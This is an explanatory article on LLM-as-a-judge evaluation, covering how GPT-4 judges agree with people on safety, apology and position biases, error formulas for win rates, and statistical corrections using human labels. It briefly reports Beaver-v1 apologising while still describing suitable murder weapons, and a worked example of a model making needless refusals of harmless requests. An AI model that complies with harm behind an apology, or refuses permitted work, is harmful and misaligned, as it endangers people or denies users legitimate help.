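The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo agrees with people most often on CSAM, which makes up half the dataset, and averages only 62% agreement on the other half. A safety evaluation with a different mix could easily get a rate several points away from 67% with the same judge. The differences between judges on self-harm mean little, because 108 pairs give a margin of error of about nine points either way. However, all eleven judges scored below 60% in that category.

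Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe their agreement rates on safety as significantly lower than those for general quality, citing the MT-Bench study. Their rates are significantly lower than that study's 85%, which leaves out ties, but not than its 66%, which counts ties as the safety study does. On this evidence, GPT-4 models agree with people about safety roughly as often as they do about helpfulness.

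GPT-4's agreement with people looks worse on safety when compared with how often human raters agree with each other. On MT-Bench, the two rates were about the same. On the CSAM pairs, the two specialists agreed with each other 97% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with their final verdict 71% of the time. Disagreement between the specialists can't explain that 26-point gap. We don't know whether the gap is as large in the other four areas because they have no matching human figure.

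Different instructions may explain some of the gap. When two responses were equally safe, the researchers encouraged human raters to choose the one of higher quality, and to declare a tie only if the responses were very similar. They told the LLM judges to declare a tie whenever the responses were equally safe. Suppose one response is a curt refusal and the other is a refusal with a helpful explanation. The human rater would choose the second and the LLM judge would declare a tie, so the study would count a disagreement even though both saw no difference in safety. If this happened on a fifth of the pairs, agreement could not exceed 80%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant don't report how often each judge declared a tie, so the size of the effect is unknown.

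The raters also had detailed training in what counts as unsafe, with a rubric and many examples, which the judges lacked. Both differences lower agreement, so GPT-4 Turbo would probably score above 67% with a fuller prompt and matching rules for ties.

### What an apology does to the verdict

Agreement with people doesn't show why a judge chose a response. Models usually refuse harmful requests with an apology, so in most datasets the apologetic response is also the safer one. A judge that only looked for apologies would agree with people fairly often on these datasets, but would fail when a response apologised and then did what the user asked.

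Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran two tests to separate apologies and other surface features from safety. In the tie test, they paired each response with a copy that differed only in one feature that should not affect safety, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost, so 0 means no preference and 100 means the altered copy won every time.

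The second test is closer to a real evaluation. The researchers had the judge compare pairs of responses from two models, then made the same change to every response from one of the models and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They did the same for the other model, and the score is the average of the two changes.

They tested five features. One was a one-sentence apology saying that the chatbot could not respond to the request, placed before the complete original response. The others were a made-up source, a closing offer of further help, a wordier rewrite with the same meaning, and a change in which response came first. These are the results for two GPT-4 judges.

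| Change | Tie test, GPT-4 Turbo | Tie test, GPT-4o | Change in win rate, GPT-4 Turbo | Change in win rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | +97 | +83 | +15 | +13 |
| Made-up source | −10 | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Closing offer of help | −14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wordier rewrite | −25 | −14 | −1 | −1 |
| Shown first | +5 | 0 | −4 | −15 |

A score of +97 means that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy in at least 97% of comparisons, although the harmful text below the apology was identical and it could have declared a tie. A user who wanted the harmful text would get all of it from either copy, though the apologetic one is arguably very slightly safer because it signals disapproval.

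The effect on win rates is much smaller because the responses in the second test actually differ. An apology can change the verdict when two responses are about equally safe, but not when one is plainly more dangerous. Even so, a 15-point shift would raise an evenly matched model's win rate from 50% to 65%, which many papers would report as a clear improvement in safety.

Aligned models sometimes write responses like the altered copies. When Dai and colleagues attacked their own models to find weaknesses, one successful type of attack produced responses that refused a request but still gave harmful information. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to respond, discussed which weapons would suit the purpose, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues describe such responses as an intermediate stage towards a model that is both helpful and safe. GPT-4 could therefore give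 a model at that stage too high a safety win rate, because the model has learned to apologise but not yet to withhold the harmful information.

The judges that agreed with people most often were not the ones least affected by apologies. Command R Plus had nearly the lowest agreement in the study, 62%, but it scored −2 on the tie test for apologies and moved the win rate by only 1 point. The smaller Command R also had 62% agreement but scored −49 on the apology test, favoring responses without them. So validating a judge against human votes is not enough for safety. A team could also add an apology to a sample of its responses and check whether the verdicts change, which needs no human raters.

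Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried combining judges by majority vote. Their best panel (Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) agreed with people on 70% of pairs. It was less sensitive to surface features than most single judges, though it still favoured apologies. They picked Claude and Llama partly because one favoured the second response and the other the first, so their biases would offset each other.

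Position bias also affects safety verdicts, and for GPT-4o it was larger than the effect of an apology. The negative scores in the second test mean that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo leaned towards the response shown second. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 had leaned towards the first, so a known bias may not keep its direction on a new task. Running both orders corrects for position bias but not for the effect of apologies, because an apology stays with its response in either order.

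GPT-4 Turbo was also slightly unstable. Repeating the comparisons at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, changed 5.7% of its verdicts, more than for any other judge. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the win rate moved by only 0.5 points.

### Wordier responses did not look safer

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the shorter original in the tie test, with a score of −25, and making every response from one model wordier changed that model's win rate by about 1 point. The change was at most 2.5 points for any judge in the study. These results go against the common belief that judges reward length. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that longer responses in earlier studies also differed in substance, whereas their rewrites kept the meaning fixed.

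The judges' prompt may have helped, though. One of its two worked examples pairs a response about population control with a wordier version of it, and gives a tie as the correct verdict. The prompt therefore included a solved case of almost exactly the comparison in the wordiness test, but none for apologies. A judge without that example might behave differently. A judge could also reasonably prefer the shorter copy of a harmful response, since the longer one contains more harmful text.

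The finding is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't treat padding as a sign of safety when it judges responses to safety prompts and is told to consider only safety. It doesn't directly apply to judgments of helpfulness, where a longer response may give the user more of what they asked for.

### GPT-4 and people on the same safety training

*Safe RLHF* is one of the few alignment papers to report both GPT-4 and human judgments. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 and human raters compare Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver models on the same evaluation prompts, judging helpfulness and safety separately. They then converted the win rates to Elo scores, where the difference between two models' scores implies an expected win rate. The table gives the Elo gain from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 and the win rate it implies on the standard Elo scale.

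| | Elo gain, GPT-4 | Elo gain, people | Implied win rate, GPT-4 | Implied win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +245 | +364 | 80% | 89% |
| Safety | +268 | +238 | 82% | 80% |

Dai and colleagues call the two sets of results almost consistent. This is fair for safety, where the implied win rates are less than three points apart, but people saw a clearly larger gain in helpfulness than GPT-4 did. So GPT-4 judges don't always exaggerate improvements, although AlpacaFarm's simulated raters gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT higher win rates than people did.

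The close match on safety was fairly easy to achieve. Using the crowdworkers' labels, and assuming that harmful responses from the two models occur independently, Beaver-v3 would have the only safe response on about 52% of prompts and Alpaca-7B on about 1%. A judge that could tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and guessed on the remaining 47% where both had the same label, would give Beaver-v3 a win rate of about 75%, within about seven points of both results in the table.

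Similar win rates also don't show that GPT-4 and the human raters preferred the same responses. If GPT-4 chose Beaver-v3 on 82% of prompts and the raters chose it on 80%, they could have agreed on as few as 62% of them. Dai and colleagues don't report this agreement rate. Their results support using GPT-4 to detect a large gain in safety, but don't show how well it would compare two models that are both fairly safe.

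They do report that crowdworkers comparing responses from the first round of training agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety, and 61.7% when they gave one overall preference instead of two separate ones. On safety, these workers agreed with each other about as often as GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study. CSAM specialists agreed with each other far more often, 97% of the time. How often people agree on safety depends a great deal on the material, the raters' training, and how different the two responses are.

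### Where does a figure of 86% come from?

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, used GPT-4 to evaluate a training method called DLMA and compared its judgments with people's. They report 85.2% agreement in one test and 87.4% in another, and take the average of 86.3% as evidence that GPT-4 is a reliable evaluation tool.

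The test with 87.4% agreement used 1,000 pairs of responses made to differ in safety. A model wrote one response after a prompt describing it as law-abiding, ethical and inoffensive, and the other after a prompt describing it as illegal, unethical and toxic. The model didn't always follow these prompts, but many of the resulting pairs are easy to judge. In one example, a user asks how to run a real estate scam. One response explains how such scams work and how to avoid them, and the other gives instructions. GPT-4 should agree with people about pairs like this, so the result is of limited use for comparing two models that would both refuse such a request.

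This doesn't explain the 85.2%, which comes from existing pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the Peking University group behind *Safe RLHF*. Agreement that high would be impossible if the labels there were as noisy as the first-round judgments. When two raters from the same pool agree on 66.5% of two-way choices, even a judge that always gives the most popular verdict can match a single rater at most 79% of the time.

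The dataset's labels may be more consistent than the 66.5% agreement between crowdworkers suggests. Researchers checked a tenth of each batch of judgments and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of those they checked. But two workers who each matched the researchers' verdict 90% of the time would agree with each other on at least 80% of two-way choices, well above 66.5%. Perhaps the researchers approved any judgment they found reasonable, even when they might have chosen differently.

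Ties are a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to grade both responses from 1 to 10, so it could give them equal grades. When they used GPT-4 to compare their 7-billion-parameter model with four others on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it declared ties on 32% to 43% of them. If GPT-4 had tied on a fifth of the labelled pairs, and those ties had counted as disagreements with a human choice, agreement could not have exceeded 80%. Either GPT-4 rarely tied on these pairs or Liu and colleagues left the ties out. They don't specify which.

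If the 86% agreement in one safety study excludes ties, then that figure and the other study's 67%, which includes them, nearly match the MT-Bench figures. The match is partly luck, because the datasets and raters differ so much. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between the safety studies comes from how they count ties.

The number of raters could also affect the agreement rate. Liu and colleagues publish the guidelines for their 1,000 pairs but don't report how many people labelled them. One careful rater, or a few who had discussed the guidelines, would give more consistent labels than a large pool. GPT-4 could match those labels more easily, which would raise the agreement rate without showing that most people share those raters' view of what is harmful.

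Their 86.3% also reflects more than safety. The judge prompt asks for one overall score covering harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, with priority for harmlessness. Liu and colleagues list five disagreements between GPT-4 and people as examples of hard cases, and the prompts include questions about the worst song ever composed and how to return an item without a receipt. Neither response to those questions is dangerous, so both GPT-4 and the human rater had to choose on other grounds.

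### Refusals and the combined verdict

Refusing a harmful request is usually safer but less helpful than answering it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where one response declines and the other begins to explain the planning involved. They expect raters to prefer the refusal for safety and the explanation for helpfulness, because it does more of what the user asked. A rater who can give only one verdict has to decide whether safety or helpfulness matters more.

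Suppose a new model refuses more often than its baseline. On 30 of 100 prompts, it refuses a harmful request that the baseline complies with. On another 10, it refuses a harmless request that the baseline helps with. The two models' responses are equally good on the other 60. Ties count as half a win, and the new model's win rate depends on what the judge is asked.

| Question | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
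|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is safer? | 30 | 0 | 70 | 65% |
| Which is more helpful? | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30% |
| Which is better overall, if the judge puts safety first? | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% |
| Which is better overall, if the judge puts helpfulness first? | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30% |

The overall win rate for the same responses is either 60% or 30%, depending on a preference of the judge's that the paper may never have measured. The 60% also obscures the 10 needless refusals, which a user would notice quickly. A safety win rate alone doesn't show them at all, because refusing a harmless request doesn't lower a model's safety score, and a model that refused everything would score very well.

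The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* had the same difficulty when they judged helpfulness and safety together. They agreed with each other less often, and the researchers' approval rate in quality checks fell from at least 90% to below 80%. A model trained on these combined preferences became notably more helpful, but its safety improved much less than with separate judgments. The win rates behind this comparison came from GPT-4's judgments, according to the 2023 version of *Safe RLHF*.

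Asking GPT-4 about safety separately helps only if the prompt keeps helpfulness out of the question. The safety prompt in *Safe RLHF* lists 14 kinds of harm, then says that a response that avoids them all should also try to offer more helpful information. GPT-4 could therefore give a curt refusal a lower safety score than a refusal with useful advice. A developer may want this, but it mixes some helpfulness into the safety score. Lou and colleagues simply asked which response was more harmful or toxic, which is closer to a pure safety judgment.

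When a paper reports the two win rates separately, readers can see the trade-off between them. The paper is more informative if it also reports how often each model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

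## Can a judge agree with people often and still report the wrong win rate?

Yes, because a win rate depends on the direction of the judge's errors as well as their number. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared how GPT-4 and people judged pairs of summaries. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of judgments but gave the new model a win rate of 47%, while people gave it 58%. With a second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often (67%), but its win rate of 54% was closer to theirs.

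### How errors change a win rate

If we treat people's verdicts as the standard and leave out ties, the judge can make two kinds of error. A missed win is a pair on which people preferred the new model and the judge preferred the baseline. A false win is the reverse. Rafailov and colleagues publish what looks like a missed win from a separate experiment on dialogue. A user asked for 7 plus 2. Their model said nine and then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic, while the baseline answered only "11". GPT-4 chose 11 and called it accurate.

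Let w be the human win rate, s the chance that the judge confirms a human win, and t the chance that it confirms a human loss. The judge correctly reports a win on a share w × s of the pairs, and wrongly reports one on a share (1 − w) × (1 − t). Adding these gives:

judge's win rate = w × s + (1 − w) × (1 − t)

Subtracting w from both sides gives the error in the win rate:

judge's win rate − w = (1 − w) × (1 − t) − w × (1 − s)

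The right-hand side is the share of false wins minus the share of missed wins. The agreement rate is 100% minus the sum of those shares, so you can't tell from it alone how far off the win rate is. The four judges below all agree with people on 80% of pairs when the human win rate is 60%.

| Missed wins | False wins | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 15% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% |
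| 0% | 20% | 80% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, unless the human win rate is extreme, a judge that agrees with people at a rate of r can misstate the win rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. A judge with 85% agreement could therefore be 15 points too high or too low. In this worst case every error favors the same model, but real judges make errors in both directions, which partly cancel out.

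A judge that is equally reliable on wins and losses still gets most win rates wrong. If s and t are both 85% and the human win rate is 80%, the judge misses wins in 12% of comparisons and adds false wins in 3%, so it reports 71%. The result moves toward 50% because there are more human wins to miss than human losses to miscount. When the human votes are themselves noisy, s and t are not equal, and the judge's win rate can be further from 50% than people's, as the simulated raters' win rates mostly were in AlpacaFarm. In the earlier example of a judge that always follows the majority, s is 97% and t is only 69%, so its win rate is higher than the raters' own.

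When s and t differ, the same judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of s = 90% and t = 70%. This judge's win rate is too high when the true win rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. A model with a human win rate of 40% would get 54%, so it would wrongly appear to beat the baseline.

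### Two prompts for the same summaries

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, ran their human study to find out whether GPT-4 could replace people as judges in the main experiments. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. The baseline summaries came from a model trained by RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled at temperature 0.

They compared three sets of summaries with this baseline, chosen to cover a range of quality. One came from the DPO model, and another from a model that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example summaries. The third came from the PPO model again, but at temperature 1, where random sampling made its summaries much worse.

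The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, and each judged 25 pairs, though one finished too late to count. Two people judged each pair in the DPO and PPO comparisons, and one person judged each SFT pair. The researchers dropped human ties, which were about 1% of judgments. The judge was the gpt-4-0314 snapshot, which was given the two summaries in random order, wrote one sentence comparing them, and had to pick one.

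With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had to choose the summary that better covered the most important points in the post. The concise prompt added that a good summary is precise and concise and leaves out unimportant details.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with plain prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
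| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with people, plain prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

On the DPO summaries, GPT-4 with the plain prompt disagreed with people on 30% of judgments, and its win rate was 11 points too low. Missed wins and false wins therefore add up to 30% and differ by 11 points, so about 20.5% of judgments were missed wins and 9.5% were false wins. With the concise prompt, they add up to 33% and differ by 4 points, which gives about 18.5% missed wins and 14.5% false wins. GPT-4 made more errors with the concise prompt, but they were split more evenly between the two kinds. These are estimates because the published percentages are rounded, pool the judgments of two people per pair, and leave out ties.

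The evidence for better balance is stronger than the evidence for more errors. With 272 judgments on about 150 pairs, the gap between GPT-4's win rate and people's has a margin of error of roughly six to ten points. The 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4-point gap and the small fall in agreement could easily be.

Rafailov and colleagues say that GPT-4 with the plain prompt preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The human raters also got the plain question on their survey form, so they seem to have counted padding against a summary without the reminder that GPT-4 needed.

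The choice of prompt changes which method wins. If the researchers had used only the plain prompt, they would have reported that DPO lost to PPO, even though people preferred DPO. They sensibly used the human study to choose the concise prompt for their main results, because its win rates were generally closer to people's. But on the SFT summaries, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with people on 79% of judgments, and its win rate was still 11 points lower than theirs.

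More guidance in a prompt can also make a judge perform worse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested judges on tasks carried out by AI agents rather than on pairs of responses. When the strongest judge also received the policy document that the agents had to follow, it became too strict and did worse.

On the DPO summaries, people disagreed with each other more than GPT-4 disagreed with them. But disagreement among people distorts a win rate much less, because different raters' errors tend to cancel out, as they did in the AlpacaEval data.

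### Why ranking many models is easier

The formula for the judge's win rate can also take this form:

judge's win rate = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) × w

If s and t are the same for every model, and the judge is better than chance, the judge's expected win rate rises in a straight line with the human win rate. Given enough prompts, the judge will therefore rank the models correctly, even if every individual win rate is wrong. But the differences between models shrink. With s = 90% and t = 70%, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.

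In the DPO study, GPT-4 ranked the three sets of summaries in the same order as people did with both prompts, although all six of its win rates were too low. With the plain prompt, however, it disagreed with people about whether DPO beat the baseline. People gave DPO a win rate above 50%, and GPT-4 gave it one below. Most alignment papers report this comparison with a baseline, so a judge's success at ranking models (such as a high rank correlation with Chatbot Arena) doesn't show that a particular win rate is right. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) cites a related finding from an earlier benchmark, JuStRank, that how well a judge does on individual verdicts can differ from how well it ranks systems.

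Even the ranking can be wrong if s and t vary between models. Dorner and colleagues give an example with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They took Claude Sonnet and created hypothetical better versions by correcting some of its mistakes, then scored them all using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time. A correction didn't raise the score if GPT-4 had the question wrong, and it lowered the score if Claude had originally made the same mistake as GPT-4. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled. When they scored ten leading models using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, the order changed too.

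If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time on every model, it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only when their true scores are more than 30 points apart, unless we assume something about how its errors vary. Leaderboards are usually much more reliable than this because the judge's errors tend to be similar across models and the models differ widely. Comparing two training variants leaves less room for error because their scores are closer.

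### Correcting a win rate with human labels

A team can estimate the judge's errors by having people label a random sample of the pairs. Suppose a judge prefers a new model on 52% of 2,000 prompts, with no ties. The judge and people then both give verdicts on another 400 random prompts.

| | People prefer new model | People prefer baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new model | 180 | 24 |
| Judge prefers baseline | 60 | 136 |

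The judge matched 180 of 240 human wins (s = 75%) and 136 of 160 human losses (t = 85%), so its overall agreement rate is 79%.

One way to correct the 52% is to invert the formula and solve for w:

w = (judge's win rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1) = (0.52 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 61.7%

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

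Another way to correct the judge's win rate is to add the difference between people's win rate and the judge's on the labelled pairs. People preferred the new model on 60% of the 400 pairs and the judge preferred it on 51%, so the team adds 9 points to the judge's overall win rate of 52% and gets 61%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It also works when ties count as half a win, whereas the inversion has to be extended to handle three outcomes.

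The confidence interval has to include two sources of uncertainty, the limited number of prompts and the limited number of human labels. For each labelled pair, score the human verdict minus the judge's verdict as +1 for a missed win, −1 for a false win and 0 for agreement. Missed wins are 15% of the labelled pairs and false wins are 6%, so the variance of this score is 0.15 + 0.06 − 0.09² = 0.202. The standard error of the corrected win rate is:

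√(0.52 × 0.48 / 2,000 + 0.202 / 400) = 0.025

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 61%, from 56.1% to 65.9%. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 52.0% | 49.8% to 54.2% |
| Human labels alone | 60.0% | 55.2% to 64.8% |
| Inverted formula | 61.7% | 54.1% to 69.3% |
| Judge plus mean difference | 61.0% | 56.1% to 65.9% |
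| Weighted combination | 60.5% | 56.4% to 64.5% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and the most misleading because it accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the judge's errors. Running more prompts would only narrow it around the wrong win rate. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) tested intervals of this kind on the win rates of 73 models from Arena. They should have contained the human win rate 90% of the time, but did so for only 19% of the models.

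Adding the mean difference gives a slightly wider interval than using the 400 human labels alone. The judge's errors add noise, which at 79% agreement cancels the benefit of the extra prompts. The estimate in the last row avoids this by averaging the corrected estimate with the human-only one, using the weight that minimises the variance (here 0.48 on the corrected estimate). With the best weight, the average is never less precise than the human-only estimate.

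The inverted formula has the widest interval because it divides by s + t − 1, which is only 0.6 here, and so magnifies any uncertainty in the numerator. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real votes, using GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena and setting aside a tenth of the pairs to estimate s and t. The uncorrected win rates were wrong for all six models, and the correction reduced every error. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time, but were also wide, at 18 to 27 points.

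### Can a team reuse the judge's error rates?

The inverted formula has one advantage over adding the mean difference, which is that it still works if people prefer the new model more often on the test prompts than on the labelled ones, as long as s and t stay the same. Suppose the 400 labels had come from an older model with a human win rate of 40%. With the same s and t, missed wins would be 10% and false wins 9%, so the team would add only 1 point, instead of 9, to the new model's 52%. Inverting the formula would still give about 62%.

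The DPO study suggests that it is risky to measure s and t once and apply them to every later model, even though this would save a great deal of human labelling. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 agreed with about 65% of human wins and 77% of human losses on the DPO summaries, but about 55% and 94% on the SFT ones. Using the DPO rates to correct the SFT model's GPT-4 win rate of 27% gives 10%. The human win rate was 43%, so the correction more than doubles the error.

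Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a test with known correct answers. Judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
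|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Weighted combination, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with the same error rates for both models made a wrong conclusion much worse, and the error was not apparent from the interval. This happened because Mistral Large graded Qwen's responses moderately well but was close to chance on Gemma's. Using separate labels for each model recovered the right direction, though the estimate was still too high. Fiedler tested grades of single responses, but he points out that the same formula applies to win rates.

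Fiedler recommends estimating s + t − 1 (Youden's J) separately for each model before applying the same error rates to both. A clear difference in J rules out shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the correction with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the judge's error rates vary between regions of the responses.

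### How many human labels can a judge save?

If a team needs human labels anyway, the judge is useful to the extent that it reduces the number needed. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²). The weighted combination reaches this limit.

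For an evenly matched model and a judge with balanced errors, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives the following values.

| Agreement rate | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 labels |
| 80% | 156 labels |
| 85% | 196 labels |
| 90% | 278 labels |

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that the factor cannot exceed two when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's score. They have in mind new, leading models, which may be better at a task than the judge is at grading it. A win rate near 50% doesn't meet that condition if the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, but the table shows that the factor is below two there as well. Using GPT-4's MT-Bench verdicts, they found that the factor was below two for all six models and close to two for some.

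The same limit applies to newer judges. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons without ties. At that rate, adding the judge's verdicts to 100 human labels would estimate an evenly matched model's win rate about as precisely as 115 human labels alone, at most. The gain could be larger on easier material.

The better prompt for a raw win rate may not be the better prompt for a corrected one. On the DPO summaries, 100 human labels would be worth at most about 121 with the plain prompt and 112 with the concise one, by the same calculation. Once people's labels remove the imbalance, what matters is how closely the judge follows them from pair to pair, and the plain prompt was slightly ahead on that. (The difference is too small to be sure of in a study of this size.)

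A judge that returns a probability, as AlpacaEval's does, can help a little because a probability gives more information than a binary verdict. Dorner and colleagues found that using probabilities increased the savings on MMLU. They also expect larger savings on tasks where checking a response is much easier than writing one.

If s and t are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition requires both to exceed about 85% before the inverted formula can be more precise than estimating the win rate directly from the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

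Without a judge, a team would need about 1,020 human labels to estimate the 60% win rate in the worked example to within 3 points either way. With unlimited verdicts from the example's judge and the best weighting, it would need about 670. A few hundred labels are enough to reveal an 11-point error like the one in the DPO study, but too few to show whether a training method improved a model by 2 points.

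### Working without labels, and what to report

Some researchers have tried to correct judges without collecting a human-labelled sample. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines the verdicts of several judges, which may be biased and differ in accuracy. Their errors must be independent, however, once the method has accounted for known features of the material and the judges. This condition is demanding for win rates, because judges that all favour long or well-formatted responses will make the same errors on the same pairs. Their agreement will then look like accuracy unless the researchers have measured those features.

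Another option is to train the judge to predict how people's votes divide. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), judges trained this way predicted the human win rate between two versions of Google's Gemma model on 900 prompts more closely than before. This training also needs human preference data, and the test covered only one pair of models.

Under Fiedler's checklist, papers that do collect labels should report the type of correction, the number of labels, whether the labels came from the model under evaluation, and s and t with confidence intervals. A paper on win rates could cover most of this by printing the four counts of agreement and disagreement for each model, as in the worked example. Readers could then calculate the agreement rate, the direction of the errors and the corrected win rate.

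The same correction works for older results whose judge is no longer available. If the researchers kept the responses and GPT-4's verdict on each pair, a few hundred human judgments on a random sample of those pairs would show whether the published win rate was too high or too low.

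## Do GPT-4 and newer judges prefer longer responses?

GPT-4 and newer judges often prefer longer responses, but it depends on what the extra words contain. In 2023, GPT-4 seldom preferred a response that repetition alone had made longer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the more elaborate of two equally informative responses every time. The strongest recent judges seem to favor elaboration less, though the samples behind that finding are small. A 2026 result suggests that length has almost no effect on 21 judges, but this is probably because of how the researchers combined their data.

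A preference for longer responses is a bias only if their content doesn't justify it, so measuring the bias requires a standard for what is justified. Some researchers compare responses that convey the same thing, and count it as bias if the judge prefers the longer one. Others compare the judge's choices with human votes, and ask whether the judge favours length more than people do. If people also like wordy responses, a judge that matches their votes perfectly is biased by the first standard but not by the second.

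### Why a preference for the longer response proves little

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on three writing prompts from MT-Bench: a travel blog post about Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. Vicuna-7B wrote all 100 responses to each prompt, and their lengths varied by chance. GPT-4 compared pairs of responses in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

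GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer response, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. On the smartphone prompt, its choices varied a lot when the lengths were close. The finding may be specific to writing tasks, which Saito and colleagues chose partly because responses to other kinds of prompts didn't differ enough in length to test for this preference.

They also point out that this doesn't establish a bias, because the longer posts may have been better. A blog post that describes more sights could be more useful to a traveller. The same doubt applies to AlpacaEval, where one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to be verbose. The prompts presumably changed the content of its responses as well as their length.

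Collecting more verdicts of this kind doesn't help, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show with a short proof. Suppose that a judge's chance of preferring response a to response b depends on this sum:

(quality of a − quality of b) + c × (elaboration of a − elaboration of b)

Here elaboration is 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a terse one, and c is the credit that the judge gives for elaboration. Adding one point to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting one from c leaves the sum the same for every pair, so the predicted verdicts don't change. The verdicts therefore cannot distinguish a judge that rewards elaboration for its own sake from one that finds elaborate responses better for good reasons. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c.

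A test can separate the effect of length from that of quality by having the judge compare two versions of the same content, one longer than the other. The versions are equal in quality, so any preference that isn't due to position bias is due to the extra words.

### Repetition and filler

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on 23 MT-Bench responses that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten in which every point appeared twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

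GPT-4 failed on 2 of the 23 responses (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 (91.3%). All three judges correctly called a tie when the two responses were identical, so a general tendency to avoid ties didn't cause the failures.

With so few responses, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%, but the gap between it and the other two judges is far too large to be due to chance. The test is also easy, because repetition in a list is an obvious fault that a judge could still detect even if it generally prefers long responses.

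Later evidence mostly suggests that GPT-4 models don't favour crudely padded responses. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini penalised responses padded with obvious filler, and GPT-4 Turbo tended to prefer safety responses to wordier rewrites of them. The evidence is less clear for summaries. In the DPO study, GPT-4 with the plain prompt seemed to favour padded summaries, but Saito and colleagues cite a study in which it preferred shorter ones when assessing faithfulness and coverage. This preference appeared mainly when it graded each summary alone.

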